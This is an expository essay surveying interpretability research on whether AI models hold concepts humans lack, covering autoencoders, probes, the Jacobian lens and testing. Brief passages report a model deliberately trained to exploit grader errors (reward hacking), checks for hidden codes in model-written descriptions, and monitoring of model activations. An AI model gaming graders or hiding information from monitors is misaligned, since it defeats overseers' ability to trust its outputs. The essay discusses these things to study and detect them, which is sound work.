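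Take two distant parts of a tank of gas that has settled to an even temperature, and let Alice's latent be the temperature. It meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

The first condition means that once Alice knows the temperature, she can learn nothing more about the molecules in one part from those in the other. In the second, H measures the remaining uncertainty, and the condition means that she can work out the temperature from either part alone. Real cases usually meet these conditions only approximately, and the proof allows for small errors.

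Bob's latent must also meet the first condition, so it must account for everything the two parts have in common. This includes the temperature, because Alice can work it out from either part. Bob's latent must therefore determine the temperature. He may never have heard of temperature and may simply record how fast every molecule is moving, but the temperature can be calculated from that record.

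The second condition is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since a complete record of one part accounts for everything it shares with the other. Alice's latent can then be calculated from Bob's only if X₁ is enough to determine it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must be enough to determine Alice's latent too.

This guarantee covers less than people hoping for natural abstractions might expect, because many situations have no natural latent, even approximately. For example, the heights of fathers and sons are related, but a father's height leaves his son's quite uncertain, and no fact can both be determined from either height alone and explain the whole relationship.

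If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, the guarantee means that her natural concepts can be recovered from the system's. The system could still have other concepts. Bob's record of every molecule, for example, contains far more than the temperature. The calculation that recovers Alice's concept could also be so complicated that nobody ever finds it.

Finally, the two have to make the same predictions. An advanced system would be most useful, and hardest to check, where it predicts things that people can't. The theorem can still apply to the observations on which they agree, but the system would probably need the alien concepts that people worry about to predict the rest.

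*Natural Abstractions*, a critique of this research programme, separates the general hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the particular mathematics used to describe them. Limits on the theorem therefore don't refute the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell think everyday experience supports the hypothesis. Children can learn a new word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already have a good idea of what words are likely to refer to. Researchers also keep finding recognisable concepts in neural networks.

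Pierucci and colleagues reply that this last observation reflects the researchers' methods as much as the networks. They compare it to Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens. The space of possible representations is enormous, yet researchers keep finding ones that resemble human concepts. Most methods rely on human labels, so they would mostly find familiar concepts whether or not there were many others.

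### When models agree with each other

Researchers can avoid human labels by comparing models with each other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to Pierucci and colleagues, it holds that as models become more capable, they tend towards a shared representation of the world, even if they are trained with different objectives or on different kinds of data, such as images and text.

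Researchers can't directly compare the activations of an image model with those of a language model, so they compare the distances between activations within each model. For example, they can give one model pictures of a violin, a cello and a hammer, give the other descriptions of them, and check whether the violin is closer to the cello than to the hammer in both. Repeating this with thousands of items measures how similarly the two models organise them.

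Gröger, Wen and Brbić revised the hypothesis in 2026, calling their version the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. When they adjusted the similarity measures for model size, the evidence that models were converging overall became much weaker, but different models still tended to place the same items close together. For example, two models might both place the cello and the viola next to the violin, but one might place musical instruments as a group closer to tools and the other closer to toys.

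If only the neighbourhoods match, a translation between models could work well for small differences within a familiar topic but fail for comparisons between distant topics. The cross-domain concepts that Pierucci and colleagues imagine, linking a promise to a piece of music, would be among the hardest to translate.

Even complete agreement between models would not show that they agree with people. Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could independently arrive at the same distinction and people might still have no adequate way to describe it. Models often have similar designs and training data, so they may agree for reasons that don't apply to people.

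An early example came from image recognition. In 2013, researchers reported that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it. Other, separately trained networks often misclassified the same altered photograph. These altered images became known as adversarial examples, and many people at first thought they were simple errors.

Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2019. For example, they altered pictures of dogs until a network classified them as cats, and then labelled them "cat". To a person, the pictures still looked like dogs. But a new network trained only on such pictures learned to recognise cats in ordinary photographs fairly well. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. Different networks had been using these patterns, which would explain why the same altered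 photograph could fool several of them.

So networks can share useful features that people don't use, but these features are not good evidence for concepts that people can't grasp. Nobody has shown that people can't understand the patterns in the photographs, even though they can't perceive them. People can't see ultraviolet light either, but they understand what it is and can build instruments to detect it. The same is largely true of electronic noses, which Pierucci and colleagues mention as systems whose learned distinctions may have no natural human category.

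### An argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to take alien concepts seriously. They write M for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for the ones that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. What remains is

X = M \ H

The paper calls the members of X xeno-representations. Human concepts that the model doesn't use are outside M, so they aren't in X either.

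H changes as people learn new concepts. A chess idea that no player has ever had belongs to X today, but it moves to H once somebody learns it. Finding a concept in X would therefore not show that people could never grasp it.

One argument that models could have many concepts that people lack rests on comparing the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. At any point in a forward pass, a network's state is a list of activations, z = (z₁, …, zₘ). Call the set of all possible states Z. A property divides these states into those that have it and those that don't, so each property corresponds to a subset of Z. "The model is representing Paris" is one such property, but most are arbitrary. A network with only three activations, each either on or off, would have 8 states and 2⁸ = 256 properties.

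Now suppose that activations can take any value, so that Z is infinite. Georg Cantor proved that a set always has more subsets than members, so the properties of an infinite Z are uncountable, meaning that no numbered list, even an infinite one, could include them all.

A description in English, algebra or computer code is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. One could list all such strings by length, starting with those that have one symbol, then those with two, and so on. Each string describes at most one property, so the properties that have descriptions also fit on a numbered list. The full set of properties is too large for such a list, so some properties have no description.

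Real networks store their activations with limited precision, so Z has a finite number of states, N. There are then 2ᴺ properties, and a person could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it. But the last-layer activations of Gemma 3 1B take up 18,432 bits per token, so N is 2¹⁸⁴³², a number with more than 5,500 digits. Nearly all the properties of these states would need a description of about N bits, which is too long for anyone to write down.

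Pierucci and colleagues accept that none of this shows that a trained model uses any property that people can't describe. They say that whether a model does so is an empirical question. The argument would also apply to a thermostat. There are uncountably many sets of temperatures, and most have no description, but the thermostat only distinguishes temperatures above its setting from those below it.

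Another problem is that a trained network is itself a finite description. The parameters of Gemma 3 1B fit in a file of about 2 gigabytes, and that file, together with the relevant part of the computation and perhaps a threshold, specifies any distinction that the network computes. No trained network can therefore compute a property that has no finite description, so such properties cannot be the alien concepts that a model uses. The finite version of the argument has a similar weakness, since 2 gigabytes is far shorter than N bits.

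It is still reasonable to worry that people won't understand some of the distinctions a model makes. The model's file specifies all of them but contains no explanations, and some may have no explanation short enough for a person to follow. A counting argument can't settle how many are like this, because the number depends on what training produces. Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect a large overlap with human concepts, because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote.

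### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The best evidence that a network has learned useful concepts that people lacked comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. It was not trained on human games, so its training did not specifically favor human ideas. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the network for ideas that strong players did not already have, then tried to teach them those ideas.

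In each position, AlphaZero's search program produces a preferred line of play and others that it rates as worse. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations along both kinds of line and looked for a direction that separated them. If r⁺ is the list of activations for a preferred line and r⁻ the list for a worse one, they wanted a vector v for which

v · r⁺ ≥ v · r⁻

for as many pairs as possible, using as few activations as they could. A direction that does this consistently might stand for an idea behind AlphaZero's choices. Nobody had to name the idea first, which sets the method apart from an ordinary probe.

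Most directions found this way would be useless for teaching, so the team filtered them. They first tested whether another network could learn the idea that a direction represented. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the wrong moves in positions where the idea mattered, trained it on some of these positions, and checked whether it then chose the right moves in others.

They also tested whether each direction was new. They collected activations from AlphaZero's games and from games between strong human players, and worked out the main patterns of variation in each set. They counted a direction as new if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. This measure is sensible but indirect, because it can show that an idea is less typical of human play but not that no player has ever had it.

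In the final test, four leading grandmasters each looked for the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those positions, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. Nobody explained the ideas in words, because the researchers had only directions and examples. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often on the new positions than on the first ones, although some improved much more than others.

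The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the ideas themselves. Some of it may have come from getting used to the type of position, or from learning to expect moves that look strange. But the players were among the best in the world, so it would be surprising if a little general practice accounted for all of the improvement.

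The result counts against the most pessimistic reading of Olah's curve, because AlphaZero was far past human level and people could still learn something from its concepts. But the researchers had filtered out every concept that another network couldn't learn from a modest number of examples, and those may well be the hardest for people too. The study shows that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts can be taught, but not what proportion, because the researchers never tried to teach people the rest.

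It also shows that someone can use a concept without being able to state it. A grandmaster who has learned to find these moves may not be able to say what they have in common. Whether such a concept belongs in H depends on what "adequately relate" means. The skill may be enough for a supervisor who has to judge a model's moves, but one who has to write a rule for an automatic monitor would also need to be able to state the concept.

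### Do human concepts fade inside a chess network?

A second chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without a search program. The paper appeared in the creative AI track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

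The researchers took 1,500 chess positions that experts had labelled with strategic ideas and chose six of these ideas, including control of the centre and the knight outpost, a secure square deep in the opponent's half. They trained probes on activations from layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 to distinguish positions that showed an idea from positions that didn't.

In the early layers, the best probes were right up to about 85% of the time. By layer 15, most were right only 50% to 65% of the time, and guessing would presumably be right about 50% of the time. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do, and that the deeper layers move towards alien representations because those are better for winning.

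They also wanted to know whether the network understood these ideas or had memorised typical positions. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so memorised openings are of little use, but ideas like control of the centre still apply. The network plays standard chess at a rating of about 2750 and drops to nearly amateur level at Chess960. The researchers had experts label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each idea. The table gives the accuracy of their most successful type of probe:

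| Idea | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
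| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

The paper's abstract describes a drop of 10% to 20% when probes trained on standard chess are tested on Chess960. Its detailed results show a smaller drop in accuracy, averaging 7.6 percentage points and ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 across all three types of probe. Part of this drop may be due to the probes, which were not trained on any Chess960 positions. The probes trained only on Chess960 had a different problem, because they had to learn each idea from about 32 examples, using more than a thousand activations.

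The Chess960 results are better evidence of a weakness in the network than of concepts foreign to people. Even if the network does stop recognising knight outposts on unfamiliar boards, a person who had memorised many openings but understood little would have the same trouble.

The fall in accuracy from early to late layers is more interesting, but it also has ordinary explanations. The last layers have to produce a judgement about a move, and once the network has used its assessment of the centre to reach that judgement, it no longer needs the assessment. The small transformers that tracked belief states also dropped some distinctions by their last layer, and those distinctions were not alien to people. Accuracy could therefore fall in the same way in a network that used only human concepts.

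The information could also still be there in another format. Two of the three types of probe looked only at the activations for the move, so they would miss anything the network had shifted to another token. The third looked at all the tokens and also found a decline, but it was much less accurate than the others from the start. In an earlier case, researchers had trouble using simple probes to read the board from a network trained on Othello when they labelled the discs black and white. In 2023, others found that simple probes worked very well with the labels "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The network's concept was different from the one researchers had tried first, but anyone who plays the game could easily understand it.

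It is also unclear how much of the 85% accuracy in the early layers reflects anything the network learned. These layers are close to the input, and a probe can probably detect an advanced pawn from little more than the position of the pieces. Lomasov and colleagues don't report how well their probes did on the raw board or on an untrained network. They also don't report any causal interventions, which could have shown whether the network uses these ideas to choose its moves.

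To show that a concept that people lack had replaced control of the centre, researchers would have to find that concept in the network's deeper layers and test whether changing it changed the network's moves as predicted. They would then have to try to teach it to strong players and fail, though the failure might mean only that they had taught it badly.

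## Interpretability methods that start from the model's own representations

The probes that Lomasov and colleagues used could track familiar chess ideas but could not find any others the network might be using. To find those, researchers need methods that first identify the patterns a model uses and name them afterward. Several such methods now exist, though they all bring in human concepts at some point.

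### What a search for familiar concepts can show

Many tools besides probes need a human concept to start with. Network Dissection, a method for image-recognition networks, compares each unit with a fixed list of visual concepts, such as textures and colours. TCAV measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user defines. Researchers who extract "persona vectors" from a language model first describe a personality trait in words, then compare the model's activations when it shows the trait with its activations when it doesn't.

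These methods often succeed, but their successes reveal little about the rest of the model. Suppose a team tests a model for 50 familiar concepts and finds 45 of them. If the model uses 100 concepts in total, the team has found almost half. If it uses 100,000, the team has found fewer than one in 2,000. The success rate is 90% in both cases because it depends only on how many of the 50 the team finds.

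Pierucci and colleagues point out that the bias can remain in methods that use no labels, because researchers commonly judge these methods by whether people can name the resulting features. A feature that nobody can name then looks like a failure of the method, even if the model relies on it.

### Where sparse autoencoders break down

A sparse autoencoder needs only a large collection of activations. Its first half, the encoder, decides which units should be active for a given list of activations, h, and how strongly. Its second half, the decoder, has a direction for each unit and rebuilds h by adding the directions together:

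ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

Here ĥ is the rebuilt list, zᵢ is the strength of unit i, and dᵢ is its direction. Some versions keep most of the strengths at zero by penalising the total strength. Others, called TopK, do so by keeping only a fixed number of the largest values. The result is a long list of directions that don't have names yet.

A direction can be on this list without having much effect on the model's computation. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues on formal languages, which are artificial languages with exact rules. In these experiments, some of the autoencoder's units tracked properties of the input that people could interpret but had only a limited effect on what the model computed.

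An autoencoder's decoder can also have exactly the right direction for a feature that its encoder never detects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines toy models whose true features are known in advance. One autoencoder got a perfect precision score for matching its directions to those features, but the score tests only the decoder. It doesn't measure whether the encoder switches a unit on when its feature is present.

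Intervening on the unit is a better test, but it can give a false negative. In one check, the matching unit's direction was opposite to the true feature's, so turning the unit up pushed the output below zero. The network replaces negative outputs with zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero even though the unit corresponded to the right feature.

People name a unit by looking at the texts that activate it, but what activates a unit may differ from what it does. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) lists earlier studies in which this difference caused problems. In some, changing an autoencoder's features altered the model's behaviour in ways the activating texts did not predict. In others, pushing activations in a chosen direction had different effects on different prompts, and occasionally the opposite of the intended effect.

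Curved representations are another problem for autoencoders, because each unit has a single straight direction. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and an autoencoder can represent that circle only by dividing it among several units. In the line-break study, the researchers could label each token with its character count, which helped them see that ten such pieces belonged together. Nobody could label tokens with a quantity that people have no concept of, so its pieces might seem unrelated.

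The results also depend on how researchers train the autoencoder, and Menon and colleagues found their features very sensitive to this. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which an older type of autoencoder found more consistent features across random starting points than some TopK versions did. This inconsistency matters most for features that make no sense to anyone, because they might be accidents of one training run. If a feature clearly responds to something recognizable, such as Texas, that is some evidence that it is real.

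### Describing activations in English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of directions with ordinary English. One language model, the verbalizer, receives the activations for a single token, without the text they came from, and writes a description of them. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Both begin as copies of the model under study. If V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor, training tries to reduce the average error:

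L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The verbalizer gets more reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. To score the whole system, the researchers compare L with the error they would get by always guessing the average activations, h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A system that always guesses the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

When a copy of a model is first given the model's activations as input, it can't read them and writes nonsense. So the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read many pieces of text and suggested what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. This raised the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and training on reconstruction then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions therefore start out as one model's guesses about another, in terms that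 people use.

The method can still reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The language appeared in the descriptions well before the model began to write in it, often before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

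*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the descriptions contain knowledge that a model doesn't state when asked. One test used English essays by native speakers of nine other languages. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the writer's native language, either from the essay or from descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in the essay. They did the same with other hidden attributes, wording each question in 32 ways. With almost every wording, the model was more accurate when it read the descriptions than when it read the text.

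### What a good reconstruction proves

If the reconstructor can rebuild most of the activations from a description, the description must contain a lot of information about them, but possibly in a form that people can't read. In early experiments without the first training stage, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their readable descriptions also contained a hidden code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, all of which should destroy a code based on exact wording. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

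Even so, many claims in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Such errors remained about as common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

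These checks all test claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects are harder to check, and the best test is to edit the description and see whether the model's output changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish the couplet about the carrot, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When they made this change strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and usually ended the line in "mouse" or "house", although some of the verses were garbled.

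A description can also identify a set of activations without explaining it, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues. The reconstructor is built from the early layers of the model under study, so if the description quoted the whole original passage, the reconstructor could probably rebuild the activations by processing the passage as the model did. Nobody would then learn what the activations represent. The descriptions sometimes quote the text, but they are too short to reproduce all of it.

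Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders also miss different things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried both on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in an automatic grader, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits but none for the idea connecting them. The natural language autoencoder often described the habits as known errors of the grader, and AI agents that used it were better at finding the root cause. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned only the individual habits and not what connected them.

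The method also takes a lot of compute. Each token's description is about 500 tokens long, so it is impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Some of the training compute can be shared across models, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained for one model works almost as well on lightly retrained versions of it.

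The main difficulty with concepts that people lack is that they have to be described in English. A distinction with no good English equivalent could appear as a vague approximation, or be lost in the 20% to 40% of the variance that the descriptions don't explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words, and they are unsure whether their method would detect this.

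### The words a model is ready to use

Researchers can measure which words a pattern of activations makes the model more likely to write, without training a second model to write descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026).

Suppose someone slightly changes one activation in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the last layer's activations, both for that token and for every later one. A Jacobian is a table of all such effects. The researchers average these tables over many positions and a thousand prompts, which gives one table for each layer:

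J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the list of activations at position t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's list at the same position or a later one. The method multiplies a set of activations by J and then applies the model's own method of scoring tokens, which produces a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out patterns that tend to promote a word wherever they occur, rather than patterns that promote it in one prompt only because of something unusual about that prompt.

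When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly did, so the "spider" direction was not simply encoding the answer 8.

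The lens also shows calculations in progress. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in its activations, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and finally 49.

Every token in the vocabulary has its own lens direction. The researchers use the name J-space for everything that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations, but much of the model's reasoning depends on it. To show this, they found the model's representation of a concept without using the lens, then split it into the part inside J-space and the part outside. They exchanged each part separately with the matching part of another concept:

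| Test | Lens directions exchanged | Part inside J-space exchanged | Part outside J-space exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has thought of (new item among its five likeliest answers) | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a two-step question (new answer is the likeliest) | 60% | 61% | 28% |

In the first test, the part inside J-space made up only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. In the second test, the 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering J-space in later layers.

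These results are also a reason for caution in interpreting the reconstruction scores of natural language autoencoders. If 7% of the variance can largely determine what a model reports, a description that explains 70% of it could still leave out something important.

### What happens outside J-space

The model can do much without J-space. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while it read the question. The model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

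Line lengths gave a similar result. While the model continued a passage and broke its lines in the right places, the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the model answered 46. Replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines. So the model can use a quantity that the lens doesn't show.

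In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. The model's performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed, but its accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero with the most extensive removal. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

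Processing outside J-space may not all be routine. The researchers report that the sparse autoencoder features outside it mostly relate to grammar and bookkeeping, but this covers only the features that an autoencoder found and someone managed to interpret. Other surveys of familiar features have the same weakness. The researchers also accept that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass J-space.

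Even inside J-space, the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate to each other, and its lists for the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether these are noise, concepts that need more than one token, or real content that they failed to recognise. Anyone looking for concepts that people lack might start with these unexplained lists, but would need another tool to study the concepts.

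### Teaching people and models new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed making new words for model concepts that existing words don't fit. They add each new word to a model's vocabulary as a token and train only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training examples show the behaviour that the word should produce. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made its answers more varied.

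A person can then use the new word in an ordinary sentence, for example to ask for an answer with more or less of the quality it stands for. This is more flexible than changing activations directly, because the model can combine the word with the rest of the prompt.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain what the new words meant. To check an explanation, they put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it produced the same behaviour. Some explanations contained what they called machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept but have a similar effect on the model.

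A machine-only synonym is a small example of a model and a person using the same English word differently. It doesn't show that the model has a concept people can't grasp, because the researchers knew what behaviour they had trained the new word to produce. These experiments also started from human labels, such as answer length and flattery. Researchers could instead train a word on examples that strongly activate an unnamed feature. People might learn to use such a word from experience without being able to define it, much as people who studied AlphaZero's moves learned to find them.

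### Identify, intervene, then interpret

Pierucci and colleagues propose a procedure for studying a representation before anyone knows what it means. Researchers first find a pattern that recurs reliably, then change it and measure the effects, and only afterwards try to name it. The following example, in which the feature and numbers are invented, shows how this might work.

Suppose a company uses a language model to order supplies. A sparse autoencoder finds a unit that is active on certain delivery notes, some commentaries on chess games and a few letters of apology. Nobody can see what these have in common. When researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, they find a unit with almost the same direction, and it responds to the same kinds of text in new documents. In exploratory tests, increasing the unit's activation seems to make the model ask the supplier more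 questions before it places an order.

The researchers now have to test this effect on new orders, using a method they have fixed in advance. Otherwise, they might only have found the most striking coincidence among thousands of units. Let Z be the activity of unit 8812, z its normal value for a particular order, δ the amount they add, and Y whether the model asks a question. The unit has an effect if

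P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

The word "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. They also try replacing z with a reference value, z_ref. Pierucci and colleagues warn that a value of zero doesn't necessarily mean the representation is absent, so the researchers might use the unit's average value on routine orders instead.

Almost any large change to a model's activations will affect its behaviour, so the researchers also add random directions of the same size, check that the model still writes fluently, and repeat the test with differently worded prompts. Suppose the model asks a question for 20% of orders after a random change, and for 45% (9 of 20) when they turn up unit 8812.

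Pierucci and colleagues suggest measuring the strength of such evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

BF₁₀ = P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₀)

Under the null hypothesis, H₀, unit 8812 is no different from a random direction, so the chance of a question stays at 20%. The probability of exactly 9 questions in 20 orders is then about 0.0074. Under the alternative, H₁, the unit has its own effect, and every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand. All 21 possible results from 0 to 20 are then equally likely, so the probability of 9 is 1/21, or about 0.048. The Bayes factor is about 6.4 in favor of H₁, which is moderate evidence for a specific effect. A full analysis would also allow for uncertainty about the 20%.

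The researchers wait until this point to try to interpret the unit. They collect possible labels, such as "politeness" or "bad news", from several people and models, and test how well each label predicts the unit's activity on new texts. If all the labels predict it poorly while the unit's effects stay the same, the unit may represent a concept that people lack.

The unit would be only a candidate for an alien concept, because an interpreter can just as easily fail to name a feature through a poor tool or a lack of imagination. Somebody might later notice that the delivery notes, the chess commentaries and the apologies all describe something that can no longer be undone. The unit would then have an ordinary description, and it would make sense that the model asks more questions when the unit is active. The autoencoder might also have merged two familiar concepts into one unit, so that no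 single label fits.

Pierucci and colleagues present their procedure as an abstract framework and report no results from it. Other researchers have carried out parts of it, including finding directions without labels and testing them by intervention. But nobody has yet shown that a real feature in a language model passes every stage and still resists interpretation.

### Is prediction enough?

Even if the researchers never work out what unit 8812 represents, they can predict when it will be active and what changing it will do. Whether this amounts to understanding is debatable, since someone who knows which pedal stops a car can predict and control the car without understanding brakes. Pierucci and colleagues reply that people can understand a representation without translating it into a human concept, by learning which other representations are close to it, what activates it and what it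 affects.

This is partly a dispute about the word "understanding", but the difference is also practical, because a description helps people predict cases they haven't tested. In the study of line breaks, researchers thought of using "@@" to disrupt the count because they knew how the model counted. A table of past interventions alone would have given them little reason to choose those two characters.

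Some safety measures don't require a description of the unit. The company could pause any large order when unit 8812 is unusually active and have an employee check it. To set this up, the company would only need to know how often the alarm catches bad orders and how often it flags good ones, and it could measure both on past orders.

Other decisions require more information. An employee who receives the alarm has to decide whether the order should go ahead, and she can't tell from "unit 8812 is active" what to look for. Suppressing the unit permanently would be riskier still, because the unit might also do something useful in situations nobody has tested. If the company started using the model for payroll, it would have to measure the alarm's reliability again, since the same change to a model's activations can have different effects on different kinds of text.

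## Testing systems whose strengths and weaknesses are not human

A model that places supply orders reliably may still do badly at payroll. A company would worry less about this with a new employee, because someone who does one kind of office work well can usually learn another. Tests for people rely on such links between skills, which may not hold for AI systems.

### What an exam assumes

Suppose a candidate correctly answers 20 random questions from a large bank. She can probably answer at least 86% of the bank, since someone with a lower success rate would get all 20 right less than 5% of the time. The same calculation works for a machine, as long as the 20 questions weren't in its training data.

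But examiners usually want to learn about more than the questions in the bank. A driving examiner watches a learner for perhaps 40 minutes, then licenses her to drive at night, in snow and in cities she has never visited. The examiner doesn't check whether she can recognise a pedestrian carrying a mattress, because practically everyone who can steer through traffic can do that too. Judging her fit to drive in all these conditions goes well beyond the test, and it depends on knowing which abilities people tend to have together. If a machine drove the route equally well, the examiner could conclude only that it can handle similar routes.

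*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) makes the same point about IQ tests. In people, skill at the puzzles in these tests may go along with a broader set of abilities, though critics dispute even that. Language models can score above the human average, but that doesn't mean they have the other abilities of a person with the same score.

### Strange intelligence

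The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and consider it more general if it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They argue that no single scale can measure this, because there is no correct way to weight so many different tasks.

For example, one system might score 90 in mathematics and 40 in reading images, while another scores 60 and 65. The first system has the higher average, 65 to 62.5, if the two subjects count equally, but the second leads 63 to 60 if reading images counts for 60% of the total.

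They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles human intelligence and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. They expect AI to be strange, with abilities far above a person's in some subjects and far below in others. Even within one subject, it may combine remarkable insight with mistakes that few people would make.

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, an absurd mistake is weak evidence about a system's overall ability. Altered photographs called adversarial examples can fool image-recognition networks, and critics have concluded that these networks never learned what the pictured objects are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this would follow only if abilities lay on a single scale, so that anyone who failed an easy task must also be bad at harder ones. People fall for optical illusions, but we don't conclude from this that they can't see.

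For the same reason, success at hard tasks doesn't guarantee success at easy ones. This matters more to a supervisor, because a system that diagnoses rare diseases can still harm a patient by misreading a label. A supervisor can infer little about a system's general ability from an odd mistake. The mistake is strong evidence of a blind spot, but a single example doesn't show how large the blind spot is.

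How far this applies to current systems depends on how strongly their abilities are correlated. If the abilities rose and fell together, a single scale would lose little information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't measure this correlation, but Astra's very uneven scores without written reasoning fit their prediction. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also endorse the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to become just like a person before it becomes superintelligent could be caught off guard.

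### When the test causes the failure

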